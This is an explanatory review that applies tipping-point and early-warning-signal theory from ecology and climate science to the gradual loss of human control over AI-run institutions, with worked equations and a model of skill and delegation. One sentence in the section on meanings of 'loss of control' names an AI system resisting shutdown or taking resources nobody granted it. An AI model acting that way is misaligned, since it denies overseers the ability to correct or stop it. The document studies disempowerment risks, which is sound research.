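# Early-warning signals of tipping points and the loss of human control over AI-run systems

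## Tipping points, early-warning signals and the loss of human control

A tipping point is a threshold past which a system moves by itself to a different lasting state. Early-warning signals are statistical signs that a system is losing stability before it reaches that threshold. It recovers more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuates more. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for these signals in lakes, forests and ocean currents, and other researchers have looked for them in epilepsy, depression and financial markets. Since 2024, some writers on AI risk have asked for similar warnings that people are losing the ability to steer AI-run systems, which are organisations, markets or pieces of infrastructure in which AI makes most routine decisions.

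A government or company could adopt a rule that when an early-warning indicator passes a stated level, people take back certain decisions from AI systems or stop handing over more. Such a rule would work only if the system has a tipping point, a signal precedes it, and the signal leaves enough time to act.

### A lake that turns murky

Ecologists usually explain tipping points with a shallow lake. The lake can be clear, with plants covering the bottom, or murky with algae and mud, and either condition can last for years. Each is an equilibrium, a state to which the system returns after a small disturbance. The processes that push it back are called restoring feedbacks. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, lists those of the clear state: the plants hold the mud down, take up nutrients from the water, and shelter tiny algae-eating animals from fish. When a storm muddies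 the water, the plants help it clear, which lets in the light they need. The murky state has its own feedbacks. Plants cannot grow in the dark, and without them, waves and feeding fish stir up the mud and the algae-eating animals have no shelter.

In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) picture the state of a lake as a ball in a valley of clear water, with a valley of murky water beyond a ridge. As nutrients from farms and sewage build up, the clear valley slowly shrinks, but plants compensate for a long time, so measurements of water clarity alone show almost no change. A storm that once did no lasting harm can now push the ball over the ridge. If nutrients keep rising, the clear valley disappears and the lake turns murky even without a storm, because murkier water kills plants and fewer plants make the water murkier still. The nutrient level at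 which the clear valley disappears is the tipping point.

Lowering a lake's nutrients to just below the level at which it turned murky does not bring the clear water back. Lake Veluwe, a Dutch artificial lake averaging 1.5 metres deep, lost its clear state in the late 1960s, when total phosphorus stood above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and regained it only when phosphorus was below 0.10. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) trace the delay through three decades of monitoring in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes from Eutrophication*. In 1979 the authorities cut the yearly phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre to about 1. Algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a fish that digs for food in the mud, kept stirring up the sediment. Clear water returned to the whole lake in 1996, after commercial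 fishing had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Ecologists call this pattern hysteresis, meaning that recovery requires better conditions than those at which the shift occurred. Ibelings and colleagues add that field data alone cannot formally prove which change caused which.

Researchers disagree about how many lakes behave like this. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They also simulated lakes with and without two alternative states. In the simulated lakes with two states, averaging several years of data left two clusters and did not improve the fit between nutrients and algae. The real lakes formed a single cluster and averaging improved the fit, as would be expected if algae responded smoothly to nutrients.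 In the 99 lakes with the longest records, phosphorus explained about 70 per cent of the variation in algae in single years and 83 per cent in five-year averages.

The two studies can both be right, because the test used chlorophyll, the pigment in algae, and in Lake Veluwe mud rather than algae delayed the recovery. Still, if the textbook case is this uncertain after decades of measurement, nobody can claim that a company or a market has two lasting states with a threshold between them without showing it for that particular system.

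### What the signals are

In 2001 Scheffer and colleagues thought early warnings of tipping points were difficult to obtain, because a system's average state hardly changes beforehand. Later work looks at the fluctuations around that average. As the feedbacks that restore the system weaken, small disturbances take longer to die away, and near certain kinds of tipping point the recovery rate falls towards zero. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Because disturbances last longer, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely (a rise in lag-1 autocorrelation), and disturbances accumulate (a rise in variance). Under strong disturbances a system may also flicker, jumping repeatedly between two states before one becomes permanent. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes flickering in one lake's sediments years before the lake turned permanently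 murky. It also describes rising variance and autocorrelation in a Wisconsin lake that experimenters pushed towards a shift by increasing the pressure from predatory fish. All these signs are indirect, and variance also rises when the weather gets rougher.

### Crossing a threshold and losing the way back

A tipping point is a level of some condition, such as phosphorus in a lake. It differs from a point of no return, which is the last moment when people could still restore the earlier state. That moment depends on what they can do and how fast.

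The point of no return can come after a system crosses its tipping threshold. In *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) modelled the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, and set its threshold at 4°C of global warming. In one run, warming peaked at 5°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, and the circulation collapsed. In another, warming peaked at 6°C but settled after 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened and then recovered. Because the circulation takes time to collapse, it did so only in the run with the longer overshoot, even though warming peaked lower in that run.

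The trade-off has a simple form when the overshoot follows a symmetrical curve (a parabola). The system escapes if

χ < 16 (τ / t)²

Here t is the time spent past the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a disturbance. The term χ is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the level at which conditions finally settle. Doubling the time past the threshold therefore cuts the tolerable overshoot to a quarter. In these models the ice cap and the Atlantic circulation allow overshoots lasting centuries, while the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon allow only decades or years. The models are deliberately simple, and their thresholds were chosen in advance. If a similar relation held for AI-run systems, people would have far less time in a market where trading programs respond within seconds than in a ministry whose staff and procedures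 take years to turn over.

The point of no return can also come before the threshold. Suppose a water authority can save a lake only by cutting phosphorus, which will take ten years to bring back below the threshold, and the lake can withstand only two years above it. The authority must then begin eight years before the lake reaches the threshold, so an alarm at the threshold would come too late. A storm can also tip a weakened lake before it reaches the threshold, and *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* gives models, one of them of a shallow lake, in which rapid change in conditions causes the shift before the system crosses its tipping point.

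The point of no return depends on which remedies are available. In the interpretation that Ibelings and colleagues favour, the phosphorus cut alone could no longer restore Lake Veluwe in the 1980s, but combining it with heavy fishing still could.

### Human control and three ways of losing it

Human control is people's ability to notice, correct and reverse what an AI-run system does. In an imaginary benefits agency where AI decides nearly every claim, staff have control if they can notice when the software starts refusing valid claims, change how it decides, and restore the missing payments. They can lose each of these abilities separately. For example, once the last caseworker who can judge a claim unaided has retired, the director may still have full legal authority to overrule the software but no way of knowing when to use it.

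*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for whole societies: people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Low influence at one moment doesn't show whether the loss is permanent, just as a lake's murkiness doesn't show whether the lake can recover. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for the means of restoration. Before this threshold, institutions can still find the money and people to rebuild human expertise. Beyond it, rebuilding would take such large and sustained investment, in competition with AI that does the work better, that no institution would rationally pay for it. The threshold is a point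 of no return in the sense used above, and it is set by cost. That paper, too, leaves open where the threshold lies for any real system.

The phrase "loss of control" has at least three meanings in this literature, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

In much writing on AI safety, loss of human control means that a single AI system acts outside the limits people set for it, for example by resisting shutdown or taking resources nobody granted it. Under this definition, people would monitor that system's behaviour.

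Loss of control can also mean that institutions gradually stop responding to people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. In the benefits agency, this can happen without any program breaking a rule. Managers hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, and over time the agency loses the ability to take them back.

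Engineers use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that a feedback loop becomes unstable. An automatic controller continually measures what a machine is doing and adjusts it. If the measurements are late or distorted, the corrections can amplify the oscillations they should damp. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, deliberately caused this instability by trimming the propeller blades of small drones. Across 247 flights of one drone, with up to 15 per cent of a blade missing, the lag-1 autocorrelation of the rotor speeds rose with the damage. With 10 per cent missing, the autocorrelation had already risen, although the drone still followed its course almost as well as an intact one. The method needs a record of undamaged flight for comparison, and it does not measure how far the drone is from the threshold of instability.

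Early warning for AI-run systems is mainly about institutions that stop responding to people. But the best data come from unstable feedback loops, because an engineer can damage a drone by a known amount and fly it again. The two cases are very different, because a drone that goes out of control has lost its stability, while an institution can run smoothly for decades after it has stopped responding to anybody.

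### Where the question comes from

Researchers have only recently linked AI risk to the theory of tipping points. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event would do so, typically one caused by a superintelligent system. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions would wear down society's resilience until a triggering event caused an irreversible collapse.

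Kasirzadeh illustrates the steps with a thought experiment set in 2040. Manipulation by AI assistants, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and the erosion of rights each do limited damage for years. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already fragile markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what has happened, and governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate. As in the lake example, the earlier disruptions reduce the size of the shock the system can absorb, and the cyberattack then exceeds it. Kasirzadeh cites the ecological work on thresholds and, in a footnote, lists open questions that include how to identify early-warning signals that a system is nearing the point "where negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process".

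Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the hypothesis is of little use because nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that attention to the connections between sectors allows better-targeted monitoring by a network of bodies that share data, as financial regulators do when they watch for systemic risk, but grants that such monitoring needs significant development. The reply gives a reason to value warning signals but no evidence that they exist. The 2040 scenario is invented, so it cannot provide that evidence either.

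Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar request for a different reason. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, buying and striking, and because these systems cannot function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That dependence obliges them to keep people fed, educated and moderately content. AI that does the same work more cheaply removes the need for people. States that live on oil revenue hint at the result, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes and can act more independently of their citizens' wishes.

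Competition drives the change, because firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that do not. A remedy in one area can worsen the problem in another. For instance, if the state supports people whose work AI has replaced, it gains leverage over them. All of this can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues call the likely outcome effectively irreversible and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They call for metrics of human influence and early-warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops between these systems. They also ask where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is "critically compromised", which assumes that such thresholds exist. Kasirzadeh's path ends in a collapse that everyone would see, which at least resembles the shifts that ecologists study. On the path that Kulveit and colleagues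 describe, output may keep growing and elections may continue while human influence declines, and a steady decline need not include a tipping point.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in both accounts and points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption matters for early warning because, if social disruption slowed AI development, the slowdown would act as a restoring feedback, and the process might stop before reaching any threshold.

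Calls for indicators have since spread to military AI, but they still don't come with a method. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats the call for thresholds and warns that control may diminish in steps too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority. It suggests that time-series forecasting might reveal the loss before the worst effects arrive, but researchers would first need a formal framework that defines what to detect.

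## Why some systems slow down and fluctuate more before they tip

Near certain tipping points, the same short equation describes how systems as different as a lake, a fish population and an ocean current respond to a small disturbance. Critical slowing down and the rises in variance and autocorrelation all follow from that equation.

Physicists described the slowing first, and Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on thresholds in the climate and in society, cites physics papers on it from 1966. Wissel brought the idea into ecology in 1984. He found that a system takes longer to return to equilibrium as it nears a threshold, and that the return time grows according to a universal law. He proposed forecasting the threshold by extrapolating from measured return times. Preliminary experiments with harvested rotifers, which are microscopic water animals, fit the law well.

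Later researchers worked out how the slowing would show up in a system's ordinary fluctuations. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) traces the link between slowing and autocorrelation to papers from 1995 and 2004, and the link between slowing and variance to 2006. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) gathered the results and argued that similar signs can precede abrupt shifts in very different systems.

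### How a disturbance dies away

Let x be the state of a system, such as the clarity of a lake's water, and let f(x) be the speed at which x changes. At an equilibrium the speed is zero. Now push the system a small distance y away from the equilibrium. Over a short enough distance any smooth curve is almost a straight line, so the speed of return is proportional to y:

dy/dt = −k y

Replacing the curve with a line in this way is called linearisation. The number k is the slope of f at the equilibrium with its sign reversed. If k is positive, the system moves back towards the equilibrium, and the solution is

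y(t) = y(0) e^(−kt)

The disturbance therefore shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time, and k is the recovery rate. The disturbance halves in a time of 0.69/k, so if k falls from 2 to 0.2, the halving time grows from 0.35 to 3.5.

In the picture of a ball in a valley, k measures how sharply the valley floor curves upwards. The top of the ridge is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because a ball that leaves it keeps rolling away. The slope of f is negative at the valley floor and positive at the ridge top. When worsening conditions bring these two points together, the slope where they meet must be zero, so k is zero at the tipping point.

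### What noise adds

Few systems get the chance to recover from one disturbance before the next arrives. Wind, rain and passing fish disturb a lake all the time. The standard model represents them as white noise, a stream of random kicks in which each kick is unrelated to the one before. With σ for the strength of the noise and ξ(t) for the kicks, the equation becomes

dy/dt = −k y + σ ξ(t)

The deviation at any moment is the sum of all past kicks, each reduced by the time it has had to die away. A kick that arrived s units of time ago has shrunk by the factor e^(−ks). Variance depends on the square of a deviation, so that kick contributes σ² e^(−2ks). The variances of unrelated kicks add up, and summing over the whole past gives

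variance = σ² ∫ e^(−2ks) ds = σ² / (2k)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Halving the recovery rate doubles the variance, because every kick lasts twice as long and more of them overlap.

For the autocorrelation, suppose that somebody measures the system at intervals of Δt. Between two measurements the old deviation shrinks by the factor e^(−kΔt), while new kicks add something unrelated to it. The correlation between one measurement and the next is therefore the fraction that survives:

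lag-1 autocorrelation = e^(−kΔt)

As k approaches zero, this approaches 1.

The strength of the noise appears only in the formula for variance, so rougher weather raises the variance but does not change the autocorrelation. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) say in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* that researchers often report the two together for this reason. Autocorrelation can also mislead, because it rises when the disturbances themselves become more persistent, for example when wet years start to follow one another, even if the recovery rate has not changed.

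### A worked example

The simplest equation with a tipping point like the lake's is the fold, also called a saddle-node bifurcation:

dx/dt = r − x²

Here r measures how far conditions are from the tipping point, which is at r = 0. As conditions worsen, r shrinks. In a lake, r would be the gap between the present nutrient level and the level at which the clear state disappears.

Setting the speed to zero gives two equilibria, √r and −√r. The slope of r − x² is −2x. It is negative at √r, so this equilibrium is stable, with a recovery rate of k = 2√r. The slope is positive at −√r, so this equilibrium is the ridge. The two meet when r reaches zero, and for any r below zero x falls without stopping. The equation describes the system only near the threshold, so it has no second valley for the system to settle in.

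With noise of strength σ = 0.1 and measurements every 0.5 units of time, the formulas give these values:

| Conditions r | Recovery rate k | Variance | Standard deviation | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Distance to the unstable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.2 |

At r = 0.25 the system is three quarters of the way from r = 1 to the threshold, but its recovery rate has only halved. The recovery rate depends on the square root of r, so much of the slowing comes late. Extending a straight line through the recovery rates at these two points would predict a threshold at r = −0.5, three times as far from r = 0.25 as the real one. For a fold, k² falls in a straight line as r decreases, so extrapolating k² avoids this error.

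k changes differently near other types of threshold. At a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady system begins to oscillate, k itself falls in a straight line (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026, *From trends to optimized forecasts*). A forecast therefore depends on knowing which type of threshold lies ahead.

The pattern also appears beyond this one equation. Scheffer and colleagues used a more detailed model to simulate a harvested population, once far from its threshold and once near it. Near the threshold, the standard deviation was higher (0.091, up from 0.016), as was the correlation between successive states (0.90, up from 0.76). They also cite controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells in which researchers could observe the slowing directly.

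### Where the formula fails

The linear formula is unreliable for the last row of the table. At r = 0.01 it gives a standard deviation of 0.16, and the unstable point is only 0.2 from equilibrium, so an ordinary fluctuation would be enough to carry the system past it. In the formula, the pull back towards equilibrium grows in proportion to the deviation, however large that gets, but in the fold equation it weakens as the system nears the unstable point and vanishes there. Beyond that point, the force pushes the system further away.

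How long that takes can be estimated. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, use a formula for the average wait before noise tips such a system, which is accurate when noise is weak:

average wait = (π / √r) exp(8 r^(3/2) / 3σ²)

With σ = 0.1, the wait before noise tips the system is about 2 × 10¹⁵ units of time at r = 0.25, so noise is no danger there. The wait falls to 14,000 units at r = 0.09, about 130 at r = 0.04 and about 41 at r = 0.01. If r falls by 0.0001 per unit of time, the system spends 300 units between r = 0.04 and r = 0.01, and it will almost certainly tip during that time. An observer waiting for the autocorrelation to reach 0.90 would probably see the system tip first.

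When conditions change faster, noise has less time to tip a system early. *The dynamic saddle-node bifurcation with noise on the slow variable*, a 2025 paper, recounts earlier mathematical work in which the noise needed for early tipping grows with the square root of the speed of change. If conditions change a hundred times more slowly, noise a tenth as strong is enough.

*Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) compares the output of a climate model, in which conditions changed quickly relative to the noise, with an ice-core record, in which they changed slowly. In the equation fitted to the model output, the escape came after the threshold. For the ice core, the median estimate for the escape was 11,000 years before the median estimate for the threshold. According to the paper, it is not certain that a fold caused the ice-core shift.

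Noise also limits how long a signal is useful. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted the fold equation to sea-surface temperatures that reflect the strength of the Atlantic circulation, and assumed that conditions would move steadily to the threshold over 110 years. If each estimate of variance uses 50 years of data, the rise in variance becomes statistically detectable about 47 years before the threshold. From about 16 years before the threshold, the average time it takes noise to tip the system is shorter than those 50 years. The signal is therefore useful for roughly 30 years in their model.

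### Flickering

Flickering, the repeated jumping between two states, has a different cause from critical slowing down. It requires strong noise and a second stable state, and it can begin long before the first state disappears. The fold equation has only one stable state, so it cannot produce flickering.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, use an equation that has two:

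dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ

Here φ describes the conditions. Both stable states exist while φ lies between about −0.385 and 0.385. At φ = 0 they are at −1 and 1, with a ridge at 0 between them, and the recovery rate in each valley is 2, the same as in the first row of the table. The average wait for a jump is more than 10²² units of time with noise of strength 0.1, but about 33 units with noise of strength 0.5. The noisier system flickers even though its recovery rate has not fallen and its conditions have not changed.

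A flickering system leaves a recognisable distribution. Anyone who counts how often it takes each value will find two peaks, one over each stable state, with a dip over the ridge. If V(x) is the height of the landscape of valleys and ridges, and the strength of the noise does not depend on x, the frequency of each value is proportional to

exp(−2V(x) / σ²)

In the example with noise of 0.5, each peak is about seven times as high as the dip. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the landscape's shape from the distribution, including a valley that the system has visited only briefly.

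Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013), in *Flickering as an early warning signal*, compared flickering with slowing down in a lake model. They raised the phosphorus input over 2,000 steps until the clear state disappeared, and repeated the simulation 200 times at each noise level. At a noise level of 0.05, the lake stayed clear until close to the threshold, and variance and autocorrelation rose beforehand. At 0.25, it began to flicker after about 800 steps. Variance had already risen by then, but autocorrelation did not visibly change until the flickering began, when both rose steeply. Both fell again once the clear state had gone.

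Another set of simulations held the phosphorus input constant and increased only the noise, from 0.05 to 0.5. The lake flickered between its two states, and variance and autocorrelation rose again, although the threshold was no nearer. The rule that stronger noise leaves autocorrelation unchanged therefore holds only while the system stays near one equilibrium. Reconstructing the stability landscape was more informative than either indicator. It revealed the second state, but only once the lake was well inside the range where both states existed, and it also produced false valleys, which suggested stable states that did not exist.

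Evidence of flickering in Lake Erhai, China, is disputed. Wang and colleagues (2012) studied the remains of diatoms, algae with glassy shells, in the lake's sediment. The mix of species shifted abruptly around 2001, and the team concluded that the lake had flickered for 10 to 30 years beforehand. Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, objected that the pattern may reflect how the team processed its data more than the diatoms themselves. Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2013) responded in the same issue of *Nature*, in *Wang et al. reply*.

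If sediment samples are further apart in time than the lake typically stays in either state, successive samples land in one state or the other almost at random. Autocorrelation may then decrease while the lake flickers between the two.

An undisputed case of flickering would show that another state exists and that current disturbances are large enough to push the system into it, but not how near the threshold is. For a decision-maker, the fact that the system can already reach the other state may be more urgent than its distance from the threshold, since any one of the jumps could turn out to be permanent.

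### Lopsided fluctuations and similar neighbours

Two other signs appear often in this literature. The first is skewness, a lopsided distribution. In the fold equation at r = 0.04, the equilibrium is at 0.2. A system kicked 0.1 above it starts back at a speed of 0.05, but one kicked 0.1 below it, towards the ridge, starts back at only 0.03. The system therefore spends more time on the side nearer the ridge, and the distribution has a longer tail there. Stronger disturbances can produce the same tail without any change in conditions.

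Spatial correlation applies to systems made of many connected parts, such as patches of vegetation or linked markets. As each part recovers more slowly on its own, its neighbours influence it more, and neighbouring parts tend to become more alike. In some drylands, however, the vegetation forms regular patterns, and models predict that these change from mazes to spots before the land turns bare. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that no single spatial pattern signals every kind of transition.

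### What the theory assumes

The derivation assumes an equilibrium. A system that cycles or drifts slowly because of its internal dynamics has no fixed point from which to measure a deviation, so the formulas do not apply to it without changes. The noise must also be small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold.

The theory requires conditions to change slowly compared with the system's recovery, and random kicks to come and go quickly compared with it. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) make both requirements explicit in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*. The first eventually fails because recovery slows as the system nears the threshold. Suppose that the threshold is at r = 0 and r falls by 0.001 per unit of time. At r = 1, the system needs about half a unit to recover, and the threshold is 1,000 units away. At r = 0.01, it needs 5 units and has only 10 left, so it can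 no longer keep up with its moving equilibrium. The theory is therefore least reliable just before the threshold, where the signals should be strongest.

Du Plessis and colleagues add two requirements for forecasting when a system will tip. The trend in conditions must be consistent, because extrapolation fails if the pressure on the system eases or suddenly builds faster. The system must also be close enough to the threshold for a simple equation such as the fold to describe it. They note that it is often unclear how to check whether a particular system meets the assumptions.

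The equations above have one variable, while real systems have many, and near a fold only one combination of those variables slows down. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that if the measured quantity mixes that combination with others that remain stable, the signal still appears, but much closer to the threshold. In the worked example, the variance doubles from 0.0025 to 0.005 between r = 1 and r = 0.25. If the measurement also picks up unrelated fluctuations with a constant variance of 0.025, the total rises only from 0.0275 to 0.030, or 9 per cent. A flat indicator is therefore weak evidence of stability, and an observer who ignores the mixture will think the system is safer than it is.

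A rising indicator is also open to more than one reading, because a recovery rate can fall to zero without any abrupt shift. Consider a population that grows at the rate x(1 − x) while people harvest a fixed fraction h of it:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) − hx

The population settles at 1 − h, and its recovery rate is also 1 − h. As harvesting increases, both fall smoothly to zero. If the harvest instead levels off as the population grows, the same population can collapse suddenly at a fold. Recovery slows before both outcomes. A system can also collapse without slowing down first, for instance when a rare shock tips it. Le Penru and colleagues therefore recommend finding out whether a system has another state to tip into before looking for warning signals.

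## Whether loss of human control would give such signals

People could lose control of an AI-run system in several ways, and only some of them would first slow the system's recovery from disturbances. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms of tipping. In bifurcation-induced tipping, conditions change until the present state is no longer stable. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push a system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change faster than the system can follow. Any one of these is enough to cause a shift, and a real shift may combine them. People can also lose control without any tipping point, through steady drift or by deciding to hand it over.

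### Weakening, shocks, drift and handovers

In the imaginary benefits agency, experienced caseworkers overrule any software update that refuses valid claims, and then clear the backlog. If they leave a few at a time, clearing the backlog may take two weeks after one faulty update, three after a later one and eight after the next. The theory of critical slowing down describes this situation, in which a restoring feedback is weakening. Warning signs should appear as long as staff leave slowly compared with the time it takes to clear a backlog. Ashwin and colleagues caution that there is no general reason to expect change to be so much slower than recovery in any given system.

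A chance shock gives little or no warning. Suppose AI schedules the ships in a port, and eight dispatchers practise taking over from it every month. They perform as well as ever until a rival port hires all eight within a few weeks, leaving nobody to train successors. Their earlier performance could not have predicted the loss, because it was not declining. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that researchers dispute the value of early-warning signals for shifts of this kind. It also cites simulations by Boettiger and Hastings in which systems that tipped purely by chance produced more false positives than usual. Anyone who studies only past failures may therefore find apparent warnings before shocks that nobody could have predicted.

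A system that drifts steadily does not recover from disturbances, so its recovery cannot slow as it nears a threshold. Suppose a bank gives AI another 2 per cent of its lending decisions every year because this saves money, and nothing moves decisions back to people. If an outage lowers the AI's share one month, the share stays lower than it would otherwise have been. The autocorrelation is therefore close to 1 from the start, and deviations from the expected path accumulate, so their variance grows with time. An analyst who assumed an equilibrium could mistake both for signs of an approaching threshold. The bank may still reach a point at which its staff can no longer check the lending, but the fluctuations do not show where that point is.

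A deliberate handover does not show up in the fluctuations either. A parliament might vote to let AI run the electricity grid and to close the human control room on a fixed date. People could learn of the change in advance from the law, but the operators may respond to faults as quickly as ever until their last shift.

### Change too fast to follow

Rate-induced tipping is harder to judge. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) gives the example of peat soil in a warming climate. In a model of this soil, the soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature. But if the temperature rises faster than a critical rate, the soil releases a burst of carbon. This happens because the stable state moves faster than the soil can follow, even though it never loses its stability.

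In the simplest model that Ashwin and colleagues use, a system returns towards a moving equilibrium at a constant recovery rate k, and tips if it falls more than a distance R behind. When the equilibrium moves at a steady speed v, the lag settles at v/k. The system therefore tips when

v > kR

In a hypothetical city whose water network runs on AI, inspectors can correct the software only if they roughly understand the current version. Each month they close a quarter of the gap between the version they understand and the current one. If the supplier releases one major version a month, the inspectors stay four versions behind. If they can no longer correct the software once they are more than six versions behind, they lose control when releases exceed 1.5 a month. They close the same fraction of the gap each month however fast releases come, so a test of their recovery would show no slowing.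 Their growing lag would be a warning, but analysts usually remove the trend from data before calculating variance and autocorrelation, and this could remove the lag as well.

In many systems, however, the pull back towards equilibrium weakens with distance. Take the fold equation of the previous section with r = 1, and let its equilibrium move at speed v. If y is the system's position relative to the moving valley, then

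dy/dt = (1 − v) − y²

Ashwin and colleagues show that moving the valley at a steady speed v has the same effect as lowering r by v. The recovery rate is then 2√(1 − v), which falls from 2 when the valley is at rest to 1 at v = 0.75 and zero at v = 1. If the speed increases gradually, recovery can therefore slow before rate-induced tipping.

When the change comes in a burst, the warning signs may come too late. Ritchie and Sieber moved the equilibrium of a fold along an S-shaped path, at 94 per cent of the pace that would have tipped the system without noise. When the equilibrium was moving fastest, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards. Both increased before noise was most likely to tip the system, but that point came only about 1.5 time units after the fastest movement, or three times the system's normal recovery time. They calculated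 the indicators from the full probability distribution, which is equivalent to averaging over endless repetitions. Someone with a single record would have to estimate the same brief rise from a few noisy measurements.

*Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) reported a more favourable result from a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, in which both indicators rose before rate-induced tipping. But the noise was deliberately low, and the paper acknowledges that the moment of tipping was largely a guess. Signals can appear before this kind of tipping, but they are not reliable enough to base a rule on. The risk is greatest where AI capability changes quickly and its human supervisors are slow to learn.

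### A model of skill and delegation

The most detailed attempt to put a tipping point into the relation between people and AI comes from three engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a population by its skill H and by the share of tasks D that it delegates to AI, both between 0 and 1. AI capability K is a fixed number on the same scale as skill, and is unrelated to the recovery rate k. If everybody delegates to the same extent, the equations are:

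dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε means they can still learn when they have no skill left. They forget at rate β in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI is better than people and shrinks when people are better, and γ sets how strongly people respond to the difference. The last term represents social pressure of strength δ, which makes each person delegate more when others do.

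When K is below 1, the model has two stable states. People either have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0) or have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). Between these states is a saddle, an unstable point like the lowest pass on a ridge between two valleys. If ε is exactly zero, there is also an unstable fixed point where skill and delegation are both zero.

With two variables, a small disturbance has two rates of growth or decay, called eigenvalues. At full skill they are:

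−α(1 + ε) and γ(K − 1)

Both eigenvalues are negative as long as K is below 1, so small disturbances die away. As K approaches 1, the second eigenvalue approaches zero and the saddle merges with the full-skill state, which loses its stability. Above K = 1, complete dependency is the only stable outcome. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which better food for a prey species destabilises its relationship with predators.

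### What would slow down in the model

Park and colleagues suggest monitoring skill in AI-dependent work for critical slowing down and rising variance. They do not calculate which of their two variables would show it, but their equations give the answer. Let h be the shortfall from full skill. Close to the full-skill state, the equations reduce to:

dD/dt = −γ(1 − K)D

dh/dt = −α(1 + ε)h + βD

Excess delegation subsides over a time of about 1/(γ(1 − K)), and this time grows as AI improves. A disturbance to skill alone decays at the rate α(1 + ε), which does not depend on K. If a group of skilled people retires and novices replace them, the novices learn just as fast near the threshold as far from it, provided that nobody delegates more in the meantime.

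The following values use the paper's baseline settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01). The recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size.

| AI capability K | Recovery time of delegation | Recovery time of skill alone | Skill at the saddle | Delegation at the saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 19.8 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 0.85 | 13.3 | 19.8 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
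| 0.90 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 40.0 | 19.8 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Skill shows slowing only to the extent that delegation affects it. After a brief rise in delegation, skill falls and then recovers. The largest loss of skill equals 8 per cent of that rise at K = 0.5 and 18 per cent at K = 0.85. The slower of the two processes, learning or delegation, sets the pace of the last part of the recovery. Learning is the slower one until K reaches about 0.90, so up to that point the last part takes no longer than before. An agency that tested its caseworkers every year could therefore see no change in the indicator while delegation was becoming steadily harder to reverse.

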